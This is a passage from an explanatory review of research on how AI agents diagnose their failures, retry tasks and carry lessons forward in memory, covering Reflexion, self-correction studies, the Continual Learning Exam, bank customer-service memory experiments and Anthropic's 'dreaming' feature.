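1. A model divides the trace into attempts, each beginning where the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspect step and gives a reason.
3. It turns the suspicion into an edit, either a clearer instruction to one of the agents or a revised plan.
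4. The harness restores everything before that step, inserts the edit and runs the task from there, three times.

After these edits, 17.6% of the runs succeeded on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on easier research questions and 49.0% on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model criticises the finished answer and then revises it or continues working. Neither method led to success on any of 26 failed research tasks from Who&When.

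That comparison favours stepping in at the suspect step over criticism at the end. It doesn't show that each edit corrected the original cause, because neither of the other methods restarts the task at the suspect step without an edit. A model's output can vary from run to run, so restarting there without an edit might sometimes succeed. This matters most for the mathematics problems, because the agents had solved 91% of them the first time and some of the 214 failures may have been bad luck.

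Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to a browsing agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened that file, and telling it to do so changed nothing.

On the Who&When tasks, around 60% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but its tools could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, the system could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

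Replays can also produce training data. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on labelled failures. Its developers produced the labels by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults. The model beat much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Replaying a deployed agent's actions requires a saved copy of the state at each step and an environment the operator can reset. A company can restore a test database, but it can't unsend an email or put a hotel's last room back on sale. It has to replay such actions in a simulation, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

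### Comparing what the agent did with verified actions

If someone knows the correct actions, a program can find when the agent made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) did this for simulated airline and retail customer service in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. They then went through the agent's changes in order and looked for the first one after which the correct actions could no longer reach that state. Cancelling the wrong ticket might be such a change, if the airline can't reinstate it.

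Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained a wrong action. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible. With the same model, the share of failures containing a wrong action was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. A review that always looks for a wrong action will therefore often be looking for one that doesn't exist, when the useful lesson is what the agent failed to do.

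When no action had made success impossible, Naagarajan and Streif by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. This placed most labels at or near the end of the run. On three of their datasets, a rule that always picks the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, better than every method they tested there. On failures with a verified harmful action, rules based only on position did little better than chance. One model used as a judge scored 41% on the airline tasks, and 85% after they gave it the convention. Most of its original errors had come from applying a different definition of the decisive step.

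Naagarajan and Streif used verified actions to check labels, not to improve an agent, so their results don't show whether the method improves task success. The method is also hard to use in deployment, because usually nobody has written down the correct actions. An expert's correction can sometimes supply them afterwards.

In software work, a reviewer can instead run the code. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests a judge that executes code, runs tests and reads error logs to decide why an agent failed. Agreement was measured with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.833 between people and the judge using GPT-5.2 Codex, compared with 0.929 between people. Running code helped some models more than others, and weaker judges too often attributed the agent's own failure to a defective task.

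### Re-scoring earlier steps once later results are known

Hong and colleagues let a simulated robot revise its assessments during a task. After each action, a model writes a short evaluation and scores the action from 0 to 100. When the robot reaches a milestone, such as leaving a room, or has failed repeatedly, the model rescores the earlier actions using what has happened since. In the compartment example, storing the small object might score 80 at first and 25 once the larger object no longer fits.

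The system converts each revised score into a reward, r = 2s/100 − 1, so 80 becomes +0.6 and 25 becomes −0.5. It then adjusts the weights of the model that chooses actions so that actions with positive rewards become more likely and actions with negative rewards become less likely. It also trains the model that evaluates proposed actions to predict the revised scores.

With re-scoring, the robot completed 33.7% of household tasks on average. When it learned from the immediate evaluation of every step instead, it completed 15.6% and used about four times as much computation. With neither advance evaluation nor learning from results, it completed 10.4%. Re-scoring suits tasks like these because the robot can often see the physical cause, such as the small object in the way.

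Chance plays a larger part in a booking or a negotiation, so re-scoring can bring back outcome bias. A reasonable action that happened to fail would get a low score, and the agent would learn to avoid it. An operator could reduce this risk by averaging the scores of similar actions over many tasks before changing anything.

### Passing a late result back through the steps

When the only feedback arrives after the task, a system can spread it backwards over the trace. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, do this in order to decide which experiences an agent with frozen weights should keep and reuse. The last step receives the final result R as its value. The value of each earlier step t is

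Vₜ = αₜR + (1 − αₜ)γVₜ₊₁

Here γ is a discount below 1 that reduces the value passed back from later steps. A language model assigns the weight αₜ, between 0 and 1, based on the agent's note on the step. The weight is high if the note explains specifically how the step affected the result, and near 0 if the note is empty or unsupported.

In a successful three-step task with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the third step has a value of 1. If the second step has a vague note and a weight of 0.2, its value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. If the first step has a good note and a weight of 0.7, its value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.95.

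Tang and colleagues measured the benefit of the weights by removing them and treating all feedback the same. Success fell by between 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points across five kinds of task. The largest drop was in software engineering, from 53.85% to 46.15%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 26 tasks, which would make the difference two tasks. The fall in all five areas is stronger evidence than the fall in any one, but it reflects the performance of the complete memory system, not the accuracy of the individual values.

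The formula also gives every step a value with the same sign as the final result, so a mistake in a successful task still gets a positive value. In the three-step example, even a harmful first step would get at least 0.81. Tang and colleagues describe their values as heuristic signals for ranking and filtering memories, not as estimates of cause, and say that a highly valued procedure may not have caused the success.

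## Reviewing a failure and trying again

The most direct way to use a review is to attempt the same task again. The lesson doesn't have to apply to a different task, and the second result is easy to compare with the first. Most experiments on reflection by language models take this form, and their results depend heavily on how the model finds out that its first attempt failed.

### The Reflexion loop

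Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described the best-known version. It has three parts. The actor is a language model that works on the task. The evaluator, which can be a model, a program or a simple rule, scores the attempt. The self-reflection model writes an account of what went wrong. All weights stay frozen. For attempt t, the loop runs as follows:

1. The actor works on the task with any stored reflections in its context, producing a trace τₜ.
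2. The evaluator scores the trace: rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ).
3. If the score indicates success, or no attempts remain, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trace, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
5. The harness stores it, keeping only the latest few (usually one to three).
6. The harness resets the environment, and the actor tries again.

In one example from ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, both of which were on desk 1. The agent picked up the mug, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it concluded that it should look for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug first anyway, and turned on the lamp. The lamp's location was the useful part of the reflection, and it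 was still correct because the harness had put everything back.

The programming and HotPotQA results below are for GPT-4. HotPotQA is a set of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. The ALFWorld agent used GPT-3.

| Task | Without reflection | With Reflexion | What signalled a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python problems | 80.1% | 91.0% | tests the agent wrote |
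| HumanEval, 50 hardest in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | tests the agent wrote |
| MBPP, Python problems | 80.1% | 77.1% | tests the agent wrote |
| MBPP, in Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | tests the agent wrote |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | 7.5% | 15.0% | tests the agent wrote |
| HotPotQA, with search | 39% | 51% | comparison with the true answer |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | about 75% | 97% | a rule that detected loops and long attempts |

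The loop did not help in every case. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. A weaker open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on the HumanEval coding benchmark with or without the loop.

### What the evaluator supplied

For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them. The quality of these tests largely explains why Reflexion helped on one set of Python problems, HumanEval, and hurt on another, MBPP. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, where the agent often stopped revising while its program was still faulty.

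Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed, using the 50 hardest Rust problems. With reflection but no tests, the agent solved 52%, compared with 60% in a single attempt, because it couldn't tell when its code was already right and damaged it with further changes. With tests but no reflection it also solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each of these differences is only four problems, so they are suggestive at most.

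On HotPotQA, the evaluator checked each answer against the correct one, which a deployed agent would not have. Knowing that an answer is wrong helps even without an explanation, because the agent can rule out that answer and avoid changing correct ones.

The comparisons did not all control for extra attempts. On ALFWorld, the agent without reflection also got a reset and another try each time, but it stopped improving after six or seven attempts, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. On the programming problems, the agent with reflection was compared with GPT-4 writing a single program for each problem.

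### Gains that came from the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens when a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information, such as the correct answer. They call this intrinsic self-correction. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They ran up to two rounds of review, first using the correct answers to decide when to stop, then leaving that decision to the model.

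| Model and test | First answer | After review, stopping when correct | After two rounds, no outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If a model retries only the answers that are wrong according to the answer key, it never changes a correct answer, so accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. If a program took GPT-3.5's first answers, learned which were wrong and picked at random among the untried options, it would reach about 82% accuracy after one retry and 88% after two. Guessing would therefore produce nearly all of the apparent gain from self-correction.

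A poor first prompt also inflated the gains from review in one earlier experiment. A model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts but was not clearly told to use them all, so reviewing the passage for missing concepts helped. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the initial passages covered 81.8% of the concepts, and review reduced this to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and reached a similar but more qualified conclusion. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after training on large amounts of feedback data, or on tasks whose answers are easy to check piece by piece, such as listing politicians born in New York. They see producing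 good feedback as the bottleneck, because models revise well once they have it. They consider Reflexion's use of correct answers on HotPotQA unrealistic, but accept its programming and household experiments as fair tests of learning from outside information.

### Gains that came from trying more than once

As with replayed tasks, a second attempt can succeed by luck. Huang and colleagues tested whether extra attempts could explain the gains from debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. A debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

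*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of trying again from the effect of reviewing the failure. Small programming models tried 378 Python problems once, then made up to eight further attempts at each problem they had failed. Some retry prompts only repeated the original request. Others also included the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, the program and its test results, or the program, its results and an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting.

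The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 56.6% of the problems at the first attempt. It reached 68.8% with test results, the same as with only a notice of failure. Repeating the request without showing the failed program did better, at 74.9%. Reflection also reached 68.8%, but used about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces) as simple repetition.

The likely cause is anchoring, because 33% to 68% of the models' retries were nearly identical to their failed program when they saw it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The penalty shrank as the models improved, presumably because a better model's failed program is closer to a correct one. The largest model tested, with 7 billion weights, scored 82.8% with reflection and 82.0% with simple repetition, which is a statistical tie. Verma tested only small models, so the experiment doesn't show that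 today's leading agents would do better by ignoring their failures. It does mean that comparing retries with a single attempt can't establish that feedback was useful.

All of Verma's conditions also had the advantage that a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. An agent that makes nine bookings and gets one right has still made eight wrong bookings.

### Why a good first answer leaves little to gain

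Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the effect of reviewing every answer:

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. When a model is usually right, the review has more chances to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

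In two of Zhang's cases, review repaired 35% of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17.4% of GSM8K problems right at first. Review broke 19.1% of its correct answers, but it had so few that accuracy still rose by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Review broke only 5.4% of its correct answers, but that was more answers than it repaired, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. At the same repair rate and a starting accuracy of 90%, review helps only if it breaks less than 3.9% of correct answers.

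Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights, some of them trained to reason at length, and gave them no outside information. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On BoolQ, prompts that pushed harder for a change made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

### Models trained to reason and to check themselves

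The negative results of 2023 do not hold for every newer model and task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains on SAT problems, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution to these problems is easier to check than to find. Review without outside help removed about 66% of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

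The same procedure achieved much less on tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of just over one percentage point. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Large reported gains can reflect a poor starting point. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that having models criticise and rewrite their answers raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so the starting score was below chance. The gain on CommonSenseQA was 1.1 points.

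Models trained to reason at length often correct themselves before answering. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that planted errors partway through models' reasoning. Every model sometimes recovered, but only DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, avoided a substantial loss of accuracy. Such training doesn't guarantee good self-criticism, though. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own reasoning 17.3% of the time and in another model's 44.1%, which is one argument for a separate reviewer.

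Developers can also train agents to retry more effectively. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents a method that trains an agent over a series of attempts at one task, with a written reflection after each. The method assigns credit across the whole series, so a failed early attempt can still earn a reward if it uncovers something useful. *R³L* (2026) reports on models trained to reflect and retry. In most of its experiments, retries brought almost no improvement at first but became useful as training went on. Averaged over training, a model with 7 billion weights did better than its first attempt in 73.9% of retries on ALFWorld and 36.5% on WebShop, the simulated store where the original Reflexion agent had made no progress. Both simulations score every attempt, so a reliable check was still available.

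Judgments about open-ended work remain harder. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects 248 research-project decisions in which a senior scientist overruled an AI agent. In one, a small model scored zero on a set of programming tests. The agent proposed a larger model, but the scientist told it to keep the small one and find suitable tests. A later audit found that the scoring program had failed to extract the answers, so the same fault would have affected the larger model.

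Five leading models then had to choose between the agent's plan and the scientist's. At medium reasoning effort, four chose the scientist's plan less than half the time. The best score at any effort setting was 63.5%, compared with 73.4% for researchers new to the project. Asking the models to reconsider did not consistently help, and sometimes they switched from the right choice back to the wrong one. All five did worse with the project's record than without it, which may be another case of anchoring. Sun and colleagues selected decisions on which model responses varied, so these scores don't measure research judgment in general.

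### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests retries on professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles in fields from accounting to healthcare. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts and tests the repairs, checks the design's security, and writes a notice of defects for customers. Later levels reuse findings from earlier ones.

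A second AI agent grades each submission against a set of criteria, about 27 per level, and the submission passes only if it meets all of them. Levels an agent never reaches count as failed. The harness keeps its notes and skills through all 120 tasks.

Each of 17 combinations of model and harness took the exam twice. In the first run, it had one submission per level. In the second, it got diagnostic feedback and one chance to revise after a failed submission. The feedback gave only the broad category of the failure, not the individual criteria or the reference answers.

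| Harness | Model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and revision | Change (points) | Tasks finished, first → second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | +5.5 | 24 → 28 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | +13.2 | 8 → 23 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | +5.3 | 14 → 21 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8% | 33.2% | +5.3 | 14 → 15 |
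| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.3% | 25.3% | +5.0 | 5 → 10 |
| Hermes-Agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | +8.3 | 10 → 19 |
| Hermes-Agent | Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 20.3% | 30.0% | +9.7 | 6 → 15 |
| Hermes-Agent | Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | +1.0 | 3 → 3 |
| Hermes-Agent | Hy3 | 20.3% | 27.3% | +7.0 | 5 → 12 |
| Hermes-Agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | +5.5 | 5 → 16 |
| Hermes-Agent | GLM 5.3 | 22.5% | 24.0% | +1.5 | 5 → 6 |
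| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | +5.3 | 3 → 7 |
| OpenClaw | Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 14.5% | 21.2% | +6.7 | 5 → 8 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Max | 18.2% | 19.8% | +1.7 | 2 → 2 |
| OpenClaw | Hy3 | 9.8% | 14.0% | +4.2 | 3 → 7 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | −1.3 | 4 → 4 |
| OpenClaw | GLM 5.3 | 6.2% | 11.5% | +5.3 | 0 → 3 |

Sixteen of the 17 systems improved, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 286 levels (47.67%) in the second run, up from 253 in the first. Its cost rose from $411 to $721, partly because it reached more levels. The harness also mattered a good deal. Hermes-Agent passed more levels than OpenClaw with each of the six models tested on both.

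The gain combines the effects of the feedback and the second chance, as the CLE Team acknowledge. The exam's structure magnifies both, because an agent that passes a failed level on its second submission can attempt the next one. An agent that passes each level it reaches with probability 0.6 would pass 28% of all levels on average. If a second submission raised that probability to 0.65, the average would rise to 33%. To achieve this, the second submission would have to succeed on only one in eight failed levels, and some of those successes could happen without feedback.

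The two runs also differ by chance and in what the harness stored during each run. A second submission can't directly reduce the number of levels passed, so one of these differences must have caused OpenClaw's decline with DeepSeek.

A third run, with two submissions but no diagnostic feedback, would show how much the feedback contributed. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for testing scientific reasoning, describes a comparison like this, in which both versions of a model revise once but only one receives the checker's report. The CLE Team suggest testing whether knowledge kept from earlier tasks helps by comparing against a run that resets the harness to its initial state before each task.

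Grading errors can also make an agent revise a correct submission, because one misjudged criterion is enough to fail it. The grader matched human labels on 96.86% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would match them on all 27 criteria in only about 42% of levels. In practice the errors probably cluster, and many would not change the verdict.

### When a retry loop helps

A retry loop needs a check that can tell good work from bad. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and half of its retries succeed, whether or not the first attempt was right. A check that flags 90% of wrong results and 5% of right ones raises accuracy by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.07, or seven percentage points. A check that flags 50% of wrong results and 30% of right ones lowers accuracy by the same amount, even if the agent's reflections are just as well written.

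The agent also has to be able to restart the task from much the same position. A programming problem is the same on the tenth attempt, and ALFWorld returns the mug to the desk each time. But by the time a booking agent learns that a hotel has cancelled, the room may be gone and the price may have changed. Finding another room is a new, though related, task, so any lesson has to apply in different circumstances.

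Finally, the action has to be reversible. The programming agent can delete a faulty program before anyone uses it, so failed attempts use only time and computing. But a booking agent that tries four non-refundable hotels has to pay for all four. Even repeating a single request can do harm. If a payment service times out, the charge may still have gone through, so an agent that tries again may charge the traveller twice. The agent should check the payment's status before retrying, or use a request number that lets the service detect a duplicate.

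Many consequential actions can't be repeated or reversed because other people respond to them. A customer who receives a mistaken quotation may rely on it when signing a contract with a third party. Correcting the quotation the next day does not undo that contract, and the customer will read the second quotation knowing about the first. Similarly, withdrawing the false tip in Philadelphia would not have given investigators back any time they had spent on it.

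An operator can often have the agent review its work and retry before it acts, when mistakes still do little harm. The agent drafts the message, fills in the form without submitting it, or runs the change on a copy of the database. It retries until the result passes a check, then acts. This can catch a wrong billing address before the agent submits a booking, but not a bank's refusal that arrives an hour later.

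## Carrying lessons from one task to the next

The cancelled room is gone, but the agent will book other rooms tomorrow, at other hotels and for other people. The lesson "Confirm that the payment has cleared" can help with those bookings only if the agent keeps it after the session ends, recalls it at the right moment and can apply it to cases unlike the one that produced it.

### The memory pipeline

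An agent with frozen weights carries a lesson forward in six steps, and the lesson can get lost or go wrong at each one.

1. Record the trace. The trace of the hotel booking won't include the cancellation two days later unless the operator adds it.
2. Distil a lesson. A model reads the trace and any feedback, then writes a short rule or warning. "This hotel needs a second card" is too narrow if the fault lay in the billing address, while "be careful with payments" is too vague to change anything.
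3. Store it. The harness writes the lesson to the memory store, preferably with a date and a link to the trace, so that someone can check later where it came from.
4. Retrieve it. At the next booking, the harness may look up entries that resemble the task, or the agent may search the store itself. Some harnesses also load a short file of lessons into every session.
5. Act on it. The lesson is now text in the agent's context. The model may follow it, overlook it or apply it where it doesn't fit.
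6. Revise it. Later bookings may confirm the lesson or contradict it, and the hotel may change its payment system. Someone or something then has to edit the entry or delete it.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for building and testing agent memory, describes four gates a stored lesson must pass. The store must still hold the lesson, the agent must find it, the agent must use it, and using it must improve the result. The pass rates multiply, so if a lesson passes each gate 80% of the time, it helps on about 41% (0.8⁴) of the occasions when it should.

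To measure the benefit, the framework uses the comparison that the CLE Team also suggest, between a run that keeps its memory and one that resets it. If P is performance at point t in the sequence of tasks, the benefit is

ΔPₜ = Pₜ(with memory) − Pₜ(reset)

Many tests of agent memory check only whether the agent can recall something from its past. An agent could pass such a test by quoting the payment rule correctly and still book rooms no better than before.

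### How four methods fill in the steps

Reflexion keeps its notes for further attempts at the same task. Several later methods keep notes for use on other tasks, also without changing the model's weights. Four of the best known are ExpeL (2023), Agent Workflow Memory (2024), ReasoningBank (2025) and Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE (2025).

| Step | ExpeL | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | ACE |
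|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | successes and failures from a training phase | successful runs | successes and failures, as judged by a language model | runs, with correct answers or other feedback where available |
| Distil | rules drawn from comparing attempts | reusable routines without the details of one case | strategies and warnings, each with a title | short separate entries |
| Store | a list of rules, plus successful traces | a collection of routines | a growing bank of items | a structured "playbook" |
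| Retrieve | all the rules, plus traces of similar tasks | routines added to the prompt | the items closest to the new task | the playbook as a whole |
| Revise | a model edits rules and votes them up or down | new routines join the old ones | new items join the old ones | a model adds or updates single entries and merges duplicates |

In all four, the lesson normally reaches the model as text in its context, and the model can use or ignore it. The methods differ more in what they need to work. ExpeL gathers its experience in practice tasks that it can retry, which a deployed booking agent usually can't do. Agent Workflow Memory learns from successful runs, so it records no warning after a failed booking. ReasoningBank can learn from failures without a person to label them, but its judge may count a booking as successful when it only looks complete. ACE edits individual entries because a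 model that repeatedly rewrites a whole document tends to shorten it and drop useful detail.

### A bank's customers, four times over

Tablan and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on customer service for a simulated bank. In each of 97 tasks, a language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent uses tools to read and change the bank's database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. It starts without the bank's rules and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents. In published results, leading models succeed on around 25% of tasks, and the best of them reach about 40% when the essential documents are already in the prompt.

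One version of the agent started with an empty memory store, and the baseline had no memory store. Both could search the bank's documents, so any gain from memory was beyond what those documents already provided. Each version attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, for a total of 388 conversations per version, and attempted every task once before starting any second attempts.

After each conversation, the same model wrote a lesson. Agents that learned from verdicts knew only whether the task had succeeded. They stored a rule after each success, in the form "WHEN the customer wants this, THEN do that", but after a failure they stored only a warning against what they had done, because they didn't know the right action. Agents that learned from corrections also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure, with a comparison showing where their own actions differed.

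The harness did not save a rule from a correction if the rule left out critical details such as a product name or an amount. It also ignored lessons the agent tried to save during a conversation, before anyone had checked the result. The agent had to search the store itself to use a lesson later, and it got one reminder to do so at the start of each conversation.

| Model | Feedback | Single-trial success | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated on the next trial |
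|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | none (baseline) | 0.064 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | verdicts | 0.103 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | corrections | 0.170 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none (baseline) | 0.248 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | corrections | 0.397 | 62 | 0.83 |

In Tablan and colleagues' tests, corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 14.9 percentage points and that of the much weaker Mistral Large by 10.6, so the benefit of memory wasn't limited to making up for a weak model. Verdicts alone raised Mistral's success rate by only 3.9 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2). To save money, the team didn't test Sonnet with verdicts alone.

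The gains appeared only after the agents had received feedback. On the first trial, Mistral with corrections solved 9 tasks and the baseline solved 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the fourth trial, with corrections, Mistral solved 23 tasks and Sonnet had gone from 26 to 48, while both baselines stayed roughly flat.

### What the retention figures mean

The last column of the table gives what Tablan and colleagues call the hold rate, the probability that an agent that solves a task will solve it again on the next trial. They report 0.88 for Mistral with verdicts and 0.65 with corrections, so the agent given corrections, which learned more, also seemed to forget more.

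Even an agent with no memory has a hold rate above zero, because some tasks are easier than others. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its success rate is 50%, yet it repeats every success. Mistral's hold rate was 0.61 without memory and 0.88 with verdicts, which suggests that verdicts helped the agent keep the solutions it had found, although the intervals overlap. With corrections, the hold rate was 0.65, hardly higher than without memory.

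But the 0.65 mixes easy tasks with tasks that the agent could solve only after a correction. The results for individual tasks show that, with corrections, Mistral solved 22 tasks that the baseline had never solved. It repeated 13 of 23 successes (57%) on these tasks. An agent that had learned nothing would have repeated very few. Six of the 22 tasks stayed solved through at least one further trial, ten failed again at least once, and the other six were first solved on the last trial. The corrections clearly helped, but having the right rule in the store didn't make the agent reliable, so a bank would still need to check its work.

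### Had the agent learned, or copied the answers?

Each task appeared four times, so the store might simply have contained the answers. Tablan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. One of their two replies is that the rules describe situations by what a customer visibly says and does. The agent never saw the customer's hidden instructions, and the simulated customer could behave differently in each conversation, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied.

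Their other reply was to swap the memory stores. Mistral's success rose from 0.064 to 0.289 when it used the finished store that Sonnet had built, and Sonnet's rose from 0.248 to 0.314 when it used Mistral's. Notes full of shortcuts that work for only one model can make another model perform worse, so these stores must have held knowledge about the tasks.

The exchange doesn't show whether the rules were general lessons or recorded answers, because the second model faced the same 97 tasks and the rules written after a correction copied the verified actions word for word. A clearly labelled answer would help another model, just as a general rule would.

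The first trials are better evidence about new tasks. By the time an agent first attempted the later tasks, its store held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet the agents with corrections solved about as many tasks on the first trial as the baselines, 9 against 6 for Mistral and 26 against 22 for Sonnet, so lessons from one task gave little or no help with a different one. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task in the benchmark mostly depends on its own rule, and they say their design doesn't measure generalisation to unseen types of task.

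Remembering what to do in a familiar situation is still valuable, since many bank customers ask for the same things. A booking agent could likewise benefit from a correct rule about one airline's refunds, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that rule to help with hotels.

The feedback was also free of errors. The experiment ran each condition only once, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs. Tablan and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result because they work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They have released the harness and the data, so others can check the result.

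### Reviewing many sessions at once

An agent that writes a lesson at the end of a task must decide what to remember "before it knows what's next," as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) says of Claude. An agent that reviews many sessions together has more evidence. One refused payment may be bad luck, but payments refused for the same reason in twelve bookings suggest a fault in the agent's procedure.

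Anthropic launched such a review, called "dreaming", in May 2026 as a research preview for its Managed Agents service. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that searches past sessions and memory stores for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have arrived at, and a team's shared preferences. It then reorganises the notes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, dreaming reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the original unchanged.

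An operator can let the new memory take effect automatically or check the changes first. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* adds that every change to a stored memory creates a permanent version, so the operator can see what changed and go back to an earlier state.

Dreaming can't produce a lesson from the hotel's cancellation, however many sessions it covers, unless the operator has added the cancellation to the trace or the notes.

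Anthropic reported in its launch post that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests with dreaming at Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Neither company has published the tests' design, so this is a customer's claim, not an experimental result. Because a completion rate can't exceed 100%, a sixfold rise means the agents started at about 17% or less. A large gain from such a low start may come from fixing one or two recurring obstacles, and Anthropic mentions workarounds for particular file types.

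### The database task, with and without memory

Anthropic's November article also reports several experiments of its own. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains in detail how they worked. One used a task from Continual Learning Bench, a different test from the Continual Learning Exam. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it was told the correct answer and could write a note. Every question began in a new session, and only the folder of notes carried over.

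The questions differed but concerned the same database, so a lesson about how the data worked could help with later questions. To learn well, the model had to record a mistake, suggest a cause, test the suggestion and turn the result into a rule. Models differed in how far they got:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested causes but left them untested in scattered files.
- Claude Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
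- Claude Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote a correction when it had been wrong.
- Claude Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole sequence. Most of its entries gave a rule and explained how it knew the rule was right, along with earlier answers and warnings.

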